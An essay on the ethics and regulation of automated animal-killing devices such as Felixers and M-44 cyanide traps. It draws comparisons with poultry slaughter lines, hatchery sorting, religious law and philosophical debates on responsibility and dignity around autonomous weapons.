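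None of these decisions is about whether the bird should die. If a shackler removes a sick chicken, the staff will normally kill it another way. The back-up worker looks at individual birds, but he acts when the machine has failed to kill one. A person confirming each kill by a Felixer would instead be there to stop the machine from killing the wrong animal.

American plants also have government inspectors, who examine every carcass. *Poultry Postmortem Inspection* (2019), a training manual from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service, requires each inspector to have a line-stop switch within reach. But the inspectors work after the killing, and their main task is to keep unfit meat off the market.

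### What European law requires

The European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1099/2009* (2009) sets a general duty to spare animals any avoidable pain, distress or suffering during killing. It accepts that killing may cause some suffering even with the best equipment, and treats suffering as avoidable if the operator breaks a rule or uses a permitted method without keeping up with the state of the art.

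Several duties apply to a poultry line:

- Competence: people who shackle live birds, stun them, check the stunning or bleed them need a certificate of competence.
- Procedures: the operator must write down how each operation works, who is responsible and what counts as a satisfactory result.
- Checks on stunning: staff must regularly check a representative sample of animals for signs of consciousness between stunning and death.
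- Back-up: equipment for stunning an animal again must be available on the spot in case the usual equipment fails.
- Neck cutters: a plant may use an automatic cutter only if someone can establish whether it has cut the blood vessels. Staff must immediately slaughter any bird it has missed.

The rule on neck cutters in Annex III of the regulation comes closest to requiring a human check on every kill, although the check comes after the machine has acted. The law lets plants check stunning on a sample of animals, but they must find every bird whose neck the cutter missed.

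The Council of the European Union also allows exemptions from the stunning checks. It regards checks as unnecessary and disproportionate if there is enough scientific evidence that a method irreversibly kills every animal under given commercial conditions. A defender of selective devices could use this as a model and argue for less human checking where the evidence of reliability is stronger. But the standard is demanding, and a plant can control the size of its birds and the strength of its current, while a ranger can't control conditions in a forest to the same degree.

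Legal approval is weaker evidence that a method is humane, because approval can depend partly on cost. The European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser, had recommended phasing out water baths for poultry and carbon dioxide for pigs. The regulation left both recommendations out because an assessment found that they were "not economically viable at present".

### How many birds reach the tank alive

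An uncut bird reaches the scalding tank if the blade misses it and the worker does too:

share reaching the tank uncut = share the blade misses × share of those the worker misses

Suppose the blade misses one bird in 100 and the worker catches 99 per cent of those. One bird in 10,000 then reaches the tank uncut. The worker has reduced that number a hundredfold, but at 2024 American slaughter volumes, about 957,000 birds a year would still reach the tank uncut.

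A worker who backs up a machine is also likely to be less reliable the worse the machine performs. On a line running at 140 birds a minute, a blade that misses one per cent leaves him one or two birds a minute to cut. If the blade slips out of position and misses 20 per cent, he has 28 a minute, or about one every two seconds. He will probably miss a larger share of them. The Animal Welfare Institute says that back-up workers may fail to catch every uncut bird because the line moves so fast.

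American figures for the actual number come from meat inspection. Inspectors call a carcass a "cadaver" when its condition shows that the bird died from something other than slaughter. FSIS teaches them that a bright red cadaver was still breathing when it entered the scalding tank. The counts below combine USDA's *Poultry Slaughter 2013 Summary* (2014) with later editions.

| Year | Chickens condemned as cadavers | Chickens condemned with no cause given |
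|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 729,189 | No such category |
| 2013 | 680,161 | No such category |
| 2023 | 20,654 | 21.4 million |
| 2024 | 15,660 | 22.2 million |
| 2025 | 9,681 | 25.0 million |

In the first four months of 2013, inspectors recorded about one young chicken in 11,600 as a cadaver. By 2024 the figure for all chickens was one in 611,000. The drop more likely reflects a change in how cadavers are recorded than a real improvement. The last column contains birds that inspectors and the companies' own sorters removed without giving a cause, and in 2025 these made up 85 per cent of all chickens condemned after slaughter.

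Nobody can say how many of those 25 million birds were cadavers. If the share of cadavers was the same as among all chickens condemned in 2013, there would be about 540,000, and the total for 2025 would be about 550,000. If the share was the same as among the birds with a recorded cause in 2025, the total would be about 65,000. The true figure could lie outside this range.

Critics want to know how many birds felt the water in the tank, and even the older counts do not measure exactly that. Some cadavers may have died elsewhere on the line, and a bird that was breathing when it reached the tank may have been unconscious from the stunning. The counts may also miss some birds, because a bird with a poor cut may bleed enough to look normal to an inspector and still be alive when it enters the tank.

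An agency that runs Felixers could produce the same false improvement. If staff label every unclear photograph "unknown" and report only confirmed false firings, the reported error rate will fall whenever the photographs get worse.

Incident records show another kind of failure. In a letter to Congress, the Animal Welfare Institute (2022) described 212 incidents at American poultry plants between January 2019 and September 2021, roughly a fifth of the records inspectors had issued about bird handling. The most common type was drowning in the scalding tank, which usually involved a few dozen birds at most. Equipment breakdowns came second, and often left hundreds of birds to suffocate on the belt that carries them to the shacklers. An average error rate conceals these breakdowns, which harm many animals at once and which a person has to be there to stop.

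American rules, as reproduced by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, require that birds stop breathing before scalding. FSIS tells inspectors on the line to alert the plant's government veterinarian if they see more cadavers than usual. But the Animal Welfare Institute argues that compliance is effectively voluntary, because inspectors rarely take enforcement action. If that is right, human inspectors can detect failures without anyone being required to correct them.

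### Machines that sense each fish, egg or chick

Unlike the blade on a poultry line, which treats every bird alike, some newer machines in the food industry examine each animal first. Shinkei Systems, an American company, makes a robot that kills fish on fishing boats. The company says the machine uses cameras and software to locate each fish's brain, drives a spike into it and cuts the gills so that the fish bleeds, all within seconds. The robot automates *ike jime*, a Japanese method that skilled workers perform by hand.

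These are the company's claims, and independent researchers would need to test how often the spike hits the brain and how quickly the fish loses consciousness. If the claims are true, the robot could spare fish a much slower death from suffocation, which is common on fishing boats. European law would not settle the matter. For farmed fish, the Council of the European Union's regulation imposes only the general duty to avoid suffering, without the detailed rules on stunning and checks. The regulation covers animals that people breed or keep, so wild-caught fish appear to fall outside it.

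Unlike a Felixer's, the robot's vision determines where the spike should go, and its errors are mainly failures to kill cleanly. The crew decides whether a fish should die, and can return a protected or undersized one to the sea before it reaches the machine. A robot that sorted the catch by species and killed only the permitted ones would be fully selective.

Hatcheries already use machines that come closer to this. Males of egg-laying breeds do not lay, and they grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Hatcheries have therefore long sorted newly hatched chicks by sex, often by hand, and killed the males with gas or in a high-speed grinder. Germany banned this killing from 2022, which encouraged hatcheries to identify males before they hatch. Some machines shine light through the shell to detect the colour of the developing feathers, which differs by sex in certain breeds. Others test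 a drop of fluid from the egg or scan the egg by magnetic resonance imaging. The hatchery then destroys the eggs that the machine classes as male.

Here the machine's classification determines which embryo or chick dies, just as a Felixer's determines which passing animal it fires at. People choose the category to be killed, and nobody reviews the individual results. If a hatchery sorted 100,000 fertile eggs, half of them female, with a machine that was right 97 per cent of the time for each sex, it would destroy 1,500 female eggs by mistake and let 1,500 males hatch. Destroying a female egg by mistake is equivalent to a Felixer firing at the wrong animal.

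Hatcheries can accept such errors because they mostly cost money. A female embryo destroyed by mistake would otherwise have lived on an egg farm and been slaughtered when she laid less, so it is not obvious that the error harms her, and an embryo may be too young to feel anything. A false firing at an endangered quoll harms an animal that would otherwise have gone free. Hatchery sorting is therefore a good precedent for letting a classifier choose between animals, but it offers little guidance on how many mistakes a wildlife agency should accept.

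### Wheels, water and blessings

Religious authorities considered machine slaughter long before anyone built an automated line. Their rulings determine whether believers may eat the meat, not whether the killing is wrong, but to make them the authorities had to ask when a death by machine counts as a person's act.

The Babylonian Talmud (Chullin 16a) discusses two rulings about slaughter with a blade attached to a wheel, one accepting it and the other rejecting it. The rabbis reconcile them by saying that the accepted case involved a potter's wheel, which a person turns, while the rejected one involved a water wheel. Alternatively, they suggest, both cases involved a water wheel, and the slaughter is valid if it comes from the initial force of water that a person released but invalid if it comes from the force that follows. The same passage applies this distinction to homicide. A man who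 ties up another and releases water onto him is liable if the initial rush kills the victim, but if the later flow does, he has only caused the death indirectly.

Maimonides, the twelfth-century jurist, turned this into a rule in his law code, the *Mishneh Torah*. If a person releases the water and the wheel slaughters an animal on its first turn, the meat is acceptable after the fact. Meat from later turns is not acceptable, because the water is then moving the wheel by its own flow. On that reasoning, at most the first turn of an electric neck cutter could count as the act of the person who switched it on. Kosher plants still employ trained slaughterers who cut each bird by hand.

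A Felixer would also fail this test, since a ranger may have switched it on weeks before a cat arrives. But so would a snap trap, because its spring supplies the force long after the person has left. The rule concerns the source of the force, not accuracy, so a hand-turned blade that struck the wrong animal would satisfy it better than a motor that never made a mistake.

Under Islamic law, a Muslim slaughterer must say the name of God over the animal, but a line that kills thousands of birds an hour leaves little time to do so for each one. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists from many Muslim countries, ruled in 1997 that slaughter by hand is the norm, but that machines are acceptable for poultry if they meet the other conditions. Under the ruling, one blessing covers a group of birds that the machine slaughters without a break, and someone must repeat it if the slaughter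 stops. Taqi Usmani, a leading Pakistani jurist, disagrees. He argues that a blessing said when the machine starts does not cover birds that reach the blade hours later, and that a man who stands nearby reciting it is not the one slaughtering them. He recommends replacing the blade with people who cut by hand. British certifiers are also divided. The Halal Food Authority has accepted machine slaughter of poultry, while the Halal Monitoring Committee requires slaughter by hand.

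This dispute resembles the choice between approving a programme and confirming each kill. The academy allows one human act to authorise a continuous run and requires a new one after an interruption, whereas Usmani wants a human act for every death. The resemblance is limited because the person giving the blessing does not decide whether to spare the bird. Both rulings therefore offer little support for requiring human confirmation on the grounds that a person might notice a collar or a litter of young. They are more relevant to the view that a person should take part in each death, whatever the effect on errors.

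### How far the precedent reaches

Automated slaughter shows that a legal system can accept killing animals without a person confirming each kill. A Felixer may still need more control than a neck cutter. A slaughter line can do without confirmation because the farmer and the crew who filled the crates have already made sure that every animal on it is a chicken. The back-up worker never has to tell target animals from non-target ones, so his success rate is not evidence of how well a person or a machine would do so in a forest.

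The consequences of failure also differ. A chicken that the blade misses dies a worse death than it should have, but people had already decided to kill it, whereas nobody had decided to kill a wallaby that a device mistakes for a cat. An error rate that a regulator tolerates on a poultry line therefore cannot be used to judge false firings, though it may be a fair comparison for target animals that die slowly.

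A defender might answer that if the law lets machines kill billions of chickens for cheap meat, it should let them kill a few hundred cats to save a species from extinction. This argument has force against someone who eats machine-slaughtered chicken and objects to Felixers only because they are machines, but not against someone who rejects both. A better reason for the killing also does not make the device more accurate.

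European law does not extend the precedent to wildlife either. The Council of the European Union states that killing wild or stray animals to control their numbers should fall outside the regulation, because the regulation deals with animals whose killing affects the market for food and other products. The exclusion therefore does not show that legislators thought wildlife control needed stricter or looser rules.

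Some of the duties could apply to a Felixer with little change. An agency could certify the people who set it up, write down what counts as a satisfactory result and check a sample of its kills. The back-up worker is much harder to reproduce. Every chicken passes the same spot moments after the blade, so one person can finish what the machine failed to do. A cat that a Felixer has hit walks away and may die hours later, so someone would have to find it in time to give it the protection that European law gives a chicken.

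## Who answers when the wrong animal dies

If a Felixer fires at a neighbour's dog, no person chose the dog as a target. The ranger was elsewhere, the programmers never saw the site, and the committee approved killing cats. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible, because nobody controlled or could foresee what it did. Some think such gaps make autonomous weapons unacceptable, however accurate the weapons are. If the argument also holds for animals, a committee should refuse the Felixer even where it kills fewer native animals than bait does.

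### The designer, the commander and the machine

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the gap in 2004. As *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) explains, he had in mind machines that adapt to their surroundings, so that nobody can fully predict what they will do. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the idea to war. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow asks whom a court should try for the crime.

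He would blame the designers if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. And a machine that learns from experience can make choices its designers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies already hold a commanding officer responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place, because he accepted that risk when he gave the order. Sparrow thinks the same applies to an officer who sends a machine into battle if the machine is merely unpredictable. He thinks it becomes unfair once the machine really chooses its own targets, since the officer would be punished for a decision he did not control.

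That leaves the machine, but holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and Sparrow argues that nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to be held responsible for what they do.

Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because in a just war someone must be able to answer for each death. He calls this the least that an army owes its enemies, and says that failing to provide it treats them "like vermin". With this comparison he assumes that people kill vermin without moral regard, but does not say whether they should. Someone who regards a cat as a person in the moral sense can extend his argument to cats. Anyone else needs his second reason, which is that if nobody can identify the wrongdoers, nobody can prosecute them,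 and conduct gets worse. That reason applies to any animal whose death people want to prevent.

### Failure levels, as in engineering

A Felixer has no aims of its own. Its makers fixed what it fires at and a ranger chose where it stands, so by Sparrow's reasoning it is like an artillery shell, and the people who deploy it must answer for its mistakes. Sparrow objects to landmines partly because no one takes responsibility for deciding who dies, and the same objection would apply to Felixers and snap traps. A regulator can address this by requiring the people who use these devices to accept that responsibility.

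Simpson and Müller deny that there is a responsibility gap even for much more independent machines. An adult who lets a learner drive alone is negligent, even if the learner has some skill. Similarly, people who arm children are responsible for the killings that follow. On this view, an agency that released a drone that kept retraining itself would be responsible for whatever the drone killed, even if its behavior was unpredictable.

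Simpson and Müller base their own account on engineering. Every system has what they call a tolerance level, meaning how reliable it has to be, given its value, the cost of making it safer and who bears the risk. Suppose a bridge rated for 5 tons collapses. If someone drove a 7-ton truck over it, they blame the driver. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, they blame the builder and probably the inspector. But if the cause was a flood that comes once in 300 years, and making the bridge strong enough to survive it would have wasted money, they blame nobody.

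The same division works for a Felixer. A regulator sets the permitted rate of false firings, the manufacturer must meet it, and the ranger must follow the approved conditions of use. The ranger is probably at fault if a rock blocks a sensor, but the manufacturer is at fault if it knows that its device mistakes devils for cats and sells it in Tasmania without a warning.

One dead animal is seldom enough to show whether a device met its tolerance level. Simpson and Müller make this point with a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in some patients. Only figures for many patients can show whether the drug is as safe as it should be. The Australian limit for Felixers is a false-firing rate of 0.5 per cent. A device exactly at that limit would fire at about five of every 1,000 non-target animals that passed it, so it could fire at a wallaby and still be within the limit. Ten or more firings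 in 1,000 would be suspicious, because a device at the limit would produce that many only about 3 per cent of the time.

Some deaths will still be no one's fault, because the device was as reliable as it had to be and everyone followed the rules. Simpson and Müller accept this if the new weapon puts bystanders at less risk than the method it replaces and the risk is as low as technology allows. They also require people who impose a risk to be able to justify it to each individual who bears it, and not only by pointing to a lower total risk.

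That last requirement matters a good deal for animals. Where an agency already lays poison bait, quolls are safer if Felixers replace it. A farm dog next to a reserve where nobody laid bait faces a new risk and gets nothing in return. The agency can therefore justify occasionally killing a quoll by mistake, because the change makes quolls safer overall, but it can't justify killing the dog that way. It should keep the device well away from farms or not use it in that reserve.

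### Blame, compensation and explanation

People who ask who is responsible may want someone to blame, someone to pay compensation, or someone to explain and correct what went wrong. Blame requires that someone did wrong. A drug company, however, may be right to sell a useful drug and still owe money to a patient it harms. Under strict liability, someone must pay for every failure, whether or not anyone was at fault. The duty to explain and correct means finding out what happened, telling the people affected, and changing the device or the site. Sparrow holds that the relatives of someone killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why. An agency can owe an explanation even if nobody was to blame and there is nobody to compensate.

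The table applies these to three animals that a Felixer might kill by mistake.

| Animal killed | Blame | Compensation | Explanation and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet dog | Anyone who broke a rule, for example by failing to warn neighbours | The owner can claim | The owner will ask for it |
| Protected quoll | Anyone who broke a rule | No owner to claim, though a regulator may seek a fine | A regulator will probably ask for it |
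| Common possum | Anyone who broke a rule, if somebody investigates | Nobody can claim | Often nobody asks |

The ranger's fault would be the same in each case, but the chance that anyone pursues it depends on the animal. A possum of a common species has no one to bring a claim, because it has no owner and its death does not affect any population that a regulator is watching.

The same gap exists when people do the killing. Wildlife Services, the US government's predator-control agency, killed more than 2,458 animals in 2025 that it had not meant to kill, among them 258 turtles and 518 river otters, according to *“Cyanide Bombs” Killed Dramatically Less Wildlife in 2025, Data Shows* (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026), a press release from a conservation group. Two of the animals were endangered wolves, one wearing a collar, that agents shot by mistake in Oregon. The wolves' deaths made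 the news, but most of the otters' deaths were only counted in an annual table. Requiring a person to confirm each kill might have saved some of these animals, but the otters would still have had no one to make a claim on their behalf.

### The M-44

Even a device with no software can create a responsibility gap. The M-44 is a metal tube that Wildlife Services staff stake into the ground and bait with scent to attract coyotes. When an animal bites the top and pulls, a spring shoots sodium cyanide powder into its mouth. The animal dies within one to five minutes, according to *Discontinuing the use of M-44 Devices that Deliver Sodium Cyanide* (Bureau of Land Management, 2024), a bulletin from the agency that manages 245 million acres of American public land. The M-44's target profile is anything that pulls on the bait. The scent makes a coyote or fox more likely to pull, but the device cannot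 check which animal is pulling.

Predator hunters had used an earlier version of the M-44, the "Coyote Getter", since the 1930s. It fired the cyanide with a modified pistol cartridge. Living with Wolves, an advocacy group, reports that a predator control specialist patented the M-44 in 1967 as a safer replacement. President Nixon banned federal agents from using any poison on federal land in 1972, and President Reagan revoked the ban ten years later, according to Fortune (2023).

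In February 2017, Wildlife Services set an M-44 on public land near Pocatello, Idaho. The next month, 14-year-old Canyon Mansfield was out with his dog a few hundred feet from home when he saw what looked like a lawn sprinkler and touched it. The device sprayed him with cyanide powder. He washed it out of his eye with snow, but the dog, a three-year-old Labrador, died.

What went wrong can be seen without studying the machine's inner workings. The family said there were no warning signs and that nobody had told the neighbours. Local News 8 reported that Wildlife Services acknowledged it lacked the prior authorisation it needed for the site. According to *Portion of Idaho family's cyanide-trap lawsuit dismissed* (Associated Press), the government had decided months earlier to stop using M-44s on federal land in Idaho.

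It still took the family more than three years to get an answer. They sued in 2018. The judge dismissed their claims for injury from cyanide because they had not proved any ill effects. The boy's father, a doctor, later told Congress that his son had suffered headaches, vomiting and numbness for years. Such a claim is hard to prove because, according to Living with Wolves, there is no definitive test for a dose of cyanide too small to kill. The judge also dismissed the parents' claim for their own distress, but let the negligence claim go ahead.

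In 2020 the government agreed to pay $38,500, of which $30,000 was for the boy and $8,500 for the dog, according to *U.S. government agrees to pay Pocatello family $38,500 over M-44 bomb* (Local News 8). Accounts differ on what the government conceded. *Idaho family reaches settlement in cyanide bomb lawsuit* (Associated Press, 2020) says it admitted negligence, but Living with Wolves says only that it agreed not to contest negligence. The family's lawyer said the government accepted responsibility for placing the device but refused to apologise formally.

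The family therefore received compensation late, along with some admission of fault. Wildlife Services changed its practice sooner, telling its staff in April 2017 to remove every M-44 from Idaho, and it has not put them back.

### Missing or weakly enforced

In the Idaho case, people were responsible. Somebody chose the site without authorisation and somebody failed to put up signs, both ordinary failures to follow rules. But the family had no quick way to make the government answer for those failures.

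*M-44 Use and Restrictions* (USDA Wildlife Services, 2024), which contains the agency's current rules, assigns most of the relevant duties to particular people. Before placing an M-44, an employee must have the landowner's written permission and must notify every occupied home within half a mile. The employee may not place one within 600 feet of an occupied home unless the residents agree in writing. The employee must put two raised signs within 15 feet of each device, and someone else in the agency must know exactly where it is. The employee or a cooperating rancher must check each device every week, weather permitting, and a supervisor must inspect the employee's devices, signs and records at least once a year.

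These rules are stricter about people than anything snap trap makers expect, and a committee could copy many of them for a Felixer. They are weaker for animals whose deaths are unlikely to draw complaints. Staff must immediately notify senior managers if an M-44 harms a person, a domestic animal, a threatened species or a protected migratory bird. They don't have to notify managers immediately about a raccoon or a skunk, though they must still record the species.

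If an M-44 has fired and there is no physical evidence of why, the rules also require the employee to record the reason as "unknown" and not to speculate. An animal that set off the device soon after one weekly check may be gone by the next. In practice, nobody is then held responsible, because nobody knows whether the device killed the wrong animal.

Some ways of counting can miss unintended deaths. The US Environmental Protection Agency knew of two reported incidents involving the poison between January 2013 and April 2018, according to the Associated Press. But Project Coyote (2023), another advocacy group, found 2,200 unintended deaths from M-44s in Wildlife Services' data for 2014 to 2022, compared with more than 88,000 intended ones. The two counts evidently measure different things, and a regulator who looked only at incident reports would have thought the devices almost never killed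 the wrong animal.

### The ban and its removal

Accounts of the federal ban on M-44s disagree about its date and extent. The Bureau of Land Management agreed to the ban with Wildlife Services in a memorandum dated 15 November 2023 and announced it a week later. Some accounts date it to 2024, when the bureau's bulletin informed staff. The ban covered only the bureau's own land, although national parks and wildlife refuges had separate bans. *BLM bans cyanide bombs on public lands amid safety concerns* (AVMA), a report from the American Veterinary Medical Association, states that the memorandum was to last until September 2028, but either agency could cancel it with 60 days' notice.

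The agencies replaced it in April 2026 with the *Master Memorandum of Understanding* (Bureau of Land Management, 2026), which drops the ban and runs until September 2031. Wildlife Services must now notify the bureau's local office before it uses M-44s, and the bureau must reply in writing within 72 hours. According to *Trump Admin Opens Door to Resumed ‘Cyanide Bomb’ Use on BLM Land* (Public Domain, 2026), the Interior Department, which oversees the bureau, said that the memorandum does not itself authorise M-44s and that the bureau may still prohibit them case by case. *Rep. Huffman Fights Back to Protect Families, Pets from Cyanide Bombs* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026) reports that House Republicans refused a vote in June on Huffman's amendment to restore the ban.

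The agencies left a procedural gap in the new memorandum by not specifying whether Wildlife Services must wait for the bureau's reply, or whether that reply counts as consent. If another child touches an M-44, Wildlife Services can say it gave notice, and the bureau can say it never authorised the device.

The number of animals that Wildlife Services reported killing with M-44s fell from 4,664 in 2024 to 202 in 2025. A statement that accompanied the 2024 federal budget is a more plausible cause than the ban. According to the bill-tracking site LegisTrack, the statement restricted the purchase and deployment of M-44s. The ban was in force throughout both years, and fewer than 1 per cent of the M-44s that Wildlife Services used in 2022 were on the bureau's land. Nobody appears to have established the cause, but if it was the budget statement, the people who controlled the money did far more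 to reduce the killing than the lawsuit or the ban.

### What a photograph adds

A Felixer photographs every animal it fires at, while a lone shooter may leave no record. If a contractor working at night mistakes a farm dog for a fox and buries it, the owner may never find out, and the agency will not count the mistake. A Felixer would leave a timestamped photo of the dog, and the ranger who collects it has less reason to hide it because she did not fire the shot.

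The picture, if clear, can show which animal was in front of the machine, but not whether it died, because an animal hit by the gel walks away. It also can't show whose fault the firing was. For that, an investigator needs to know the settings, the software version and who chose the site. The agency holds the file and may have the most to lose from it.

Once the facts are known, blame is easier to assign when a person shot the animal. One person looked at it and fired, and he can explain why. When a device made the kill, an investigator has better evidence of what happened but must divide the fault among several people. Having someone confirm each kill does not necessarily make this easier. Sparrow observes that a pilot who fires at whatever a computer has marked as an enemy depends on the computer's judgement. A ranger who approves a kill because the software has labelled the animal a cat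 would depend on the software in the same way.

A large advantage of photographs is that they make later mistakes foreseeable. When a Felixer first hits a Tasmanian devil, the ranger may not have expected it. Once she has seen the photograph, leaving the machine armed in the same place is her decision, so she can be blamed for the next devil in a way she could not be for the first. This works only if somebody looks at the photographs, and an agency that leaves them on the memory card for three months learns nothing from them in that time.

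Collecting this evidence doesn't require an autonomous device. The Felixer leaves better evidence than most shooters do, but an agency could remove most of that difference by having its shooters record video through their rifle scopes. A trail camera beside an M-44 would also show what caused many of the firings that staff now log as "unknown".

### What to assign in writing

The Idaho case and the 2026 memorandum both suggest that responsibility gets lost when nobody has settled beforehand who must do what. Before anyone arms a device, the approving body should have a signed document that gives a name for each of these duties:

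- Error limits: who approved the programme, and how many false firings of each vulnerable species that person accepted.
- The device: who at the manufacturer disclosed its known errors, and who at the agency approved the settings and software version.
- The site: who chose it, who obtained the landowner's written consent, and who warned the neighbours and put up signs. Where two agencies are involved, the document should make clear that silence is a refusal.
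- The photographs: who looks at them, how soon, and who has the authority to switch the device off at once.
- Compensation: which budget pays the owner of a dead pet, without the owner having to prove negligence.
- Unclaimed animals: who investigates the death of a possum or a raccoon, and where the findings appear.

The last duty is the easiest to leave out, because nobody will complain if it is missing. The person who holds it should not work for the programme, but should have the same access to the photographs as its staff. An agency could also pay a fixed sum toward habitat work for every unowned animal it kills by mistake. This would not help the dead animal, but it would at least make the mistake cost the agency money.

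Naming people in this way could leave a ranger to be punished for a machine she could not control, as Sparrow feared would happen to a commanding officer. The document should therefore assign blame only for neglecting duties that people could have carried out. If a ranger correctly sets up an approved device at an approved site and it still kills a wallaby, the ranger has done nothing wrong, but the agency owes an explanation and possibly money.

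## Whether being killed by a machine wrongs the animal

Suppose an agency has assigned every one of those duties, its device never fires at the wrong animal, and each cat it hits loses consciousness before it can feel anything. Some critics would still object if the targets were people, because they think it is wrong for a machine to kill a person, even one a soldier could lawfully have shot. If the same is true of cats, no improvement in sensors or poisons could make such a device acceptable.

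### The objection as critics make it for people

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that people must treat one another as persons even in war. Whatever a soldier does to an enemy must be "aimed at him as a subject", and the enemy should "be able to recognize it and identify himself as its object". Killing can meet this condition. A soldier who fires at an enemy fighter, but would have held fire if the man had been a civilian, acknowledges him as someone who could have had a right not to be attacked. Sparrow argues that this relationship is missing when a robot picks the target, because in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

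Sparrow himself raises the objection that a robot without moral agency may be only a tool. An officer would then be using it to kill people she cannot identify, as officers already do with cruise missiles, and a relationship between her and those people may exist after all. Sparrow thinks it would be one of disrespect, and he bases this on social convention. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Shared understandings partly determine what counts as contempt, and a survey found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people. Sparrow concedes that relying on convention makes his case weaker than critics of these weapons might prefer.

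Heyns (2017), a lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argues that someone must apply their mind and conclude that force is necessary "in this particular case". He says machines cannot do this because they do not understand the importance of life or what it means to take a life. He compares autonomous weapons to a law that makes judges impose the death penalty on everyone who meets certain criteria. Many people think such a law violates the right to life because no one considers the individual. Whoever programs or activates an autonomous weapon likewise decides in advance, about a hypothetical case. Heyns also cites the philosopher Peter Asaro's argument that people cannot give a machine the authority to kill without thinking about it, because they do not have that authority themselves.

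*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) accepts that humans are not ideal actors but still defends the objection, because machines lack any conception of the value of life or the horror of a violent death. Human Rights Watch attributes this lack to machines not being living beings.

### What the critics' opponents say

Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, replies in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, that a bomb has no conception of the value of life either. If human dignity comes from people's ability to make their own choices, she argues, then every weapon that kills them against their will is incompatible with it. If dignity instead means high rank, being killed by a lower-ranking machine might insult people, but then so would being killed by a bacterium. She suspects that the argument from rank is a form of speciesism, an unexplained preference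 for one's own species.

Human killers may also show little respect, as when a frightened soldier shoots without considering the worth of the person he is shooting at. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, points out that a machine with no fear for itself could take more care to preserve life than an exhausted soldier does. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, says that the relationship Sparrow describes is missing from almost every form of modern combat.

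Zając adds that people have a right to be treated in certain ways, but not a right to be thought of in certain ways. He discusses a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule of war. If the only advice anyone could give this man is to "keep doing what you have been doing, just feel differently about it", the fault lies in his character, not his actions.

These replies refute the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely disrespectful. They are weaker against Heyns, who requires deliberation at some level of the decision to attack, but "not necessarily as far as every individual release of force is concerned". An officer who orders an air strike can meet that requirement even though the bomb cannot deliberate. The question for Heyns is how far in advance, and in how general terms, someone can deliberate and still be thinking about the people who die.

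### Whether the victim must understand the insult

A cat cannot recognise anyone's attitude towards it, so under Nagel's condition nobody can kill a cat respectfully, whether with a rifle or a machine. Either all killing of cats is disrespectful or the condition does not apply to cats. The condition gives no reason to prefer the rifle to the machine in either case.

Nagel's condition may be too strict, however. A newborn baby cannot recognise an attitude either, yet few people would deny that someone can treat a baby with disrespect. Sparrow's argument from convention requires only that people owe the victim respect, not that the victim understands the insult, since the dead soldier in his example cannot recognise anything.

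The conventions for feral cats, though, are the opposite. Sparrow assumes that people kill pests without such respect when he makes his comparison with vermin, which he repeats in the manuscript of his 2016 article. Heyns assumes the same in his remark, which Pop quotes, that death by algorithm treats people like "pests or objects". Few people think a householder insults a rat by setting a trap instead of killing it in person. Haiden also finds the intuition against automatic killing much weaker for animals, and leaves the question open.

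Most pet owners would probably be appalled if a vet left their dog alone with a machine that put it down, however painlessly. If convention determines whether being killed by a machine is an insult, a machine may insult a pet cat by killing it but not a feral one. That is an odd result for an argument about the victim's worth, since the two cats may be otherwise alike.

Conventions can also change. Sparrow wrote in Ethics & International Affairs (2016) that people once widely considered submarine warfare profoundly unethical but later accepted it, while public outrage helped get poison gas prohibited. People might come to see killing any animal by machine as an insult, but a committee cannot base a refusal on a convention that does not yet exist.

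### Whether the killer must grasp what the animal loses

Haiden thinks autonomous weapons disturb people because a non-conscious thing kills a conscious being. Even a machine that reasoned carefully about preserving life could not feel the weight of its decision. This version of the objection extends easily to animals. A cat is conscious, and a Felixer understands a cat's life no better than a military robot understands a person's. How much consciousness matters for different species is a separate question.

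But a snap trap and the blade on a poultry line don't understand anything either. Anyone who thinks a killer must appreciate the victim's loss, and who regards the device as the killer, has to condemn the trap and the blade as well. The alternative is to treat the device as a tool, as Sparrow suggests for simpler weapons. The killers are then the people who approved and armed it, and they can appreciate what a cat loses. The Felixer has no aims of its own, so it is much closer to a tool than to an agent. If it is treated as a tool, the objection depends on whether those people gave the cats any thought.

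### Three accounts of an animal's worth

The objection also assumes that the victim has a worth that the killer ought to recognise. In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher (2016) calls human dignity "an essentially open concept", but according to Zając he regards applying the idea to anything other than human individuals as illegitimate and "inflationary". Even if he is right about the word "dignity", animals could still have a worth of their own, and three well-known philosophers have argued that they do.

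Tom Regan held that every "subject of a life" has inherent value. He meant a being with desires, memories and a welfare of its own, which includes any normal adult cat. Such a being can be wronged even if it does not understand morality. Regan's argument therefore supplies the missing premise, but it is broader than the objection needs. On his view, it is wrong to treat the animal as a mere resource, and anyone who thinks a cull does that will object as strongly to a ranger shooting the animal as to a machine killing it.

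Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, distinguishes in *Fellow Creatures* between two ways of being an end in oneself. Only rational beings are ends in the sense that they can make moral laws that bind one another. But animals are also ends in the sense that things can go well or badly for them, and people who treat their own good as important cannot consistently ignore an animal's. To treat a cat as an end in this second sense, people must count its good when they decide what to do. Only a being that deliberates can do that, so Korsgaard's view gives some support to Heyns's demand for a human mind, although it does not require the deliberation to happen at the time of the killing.

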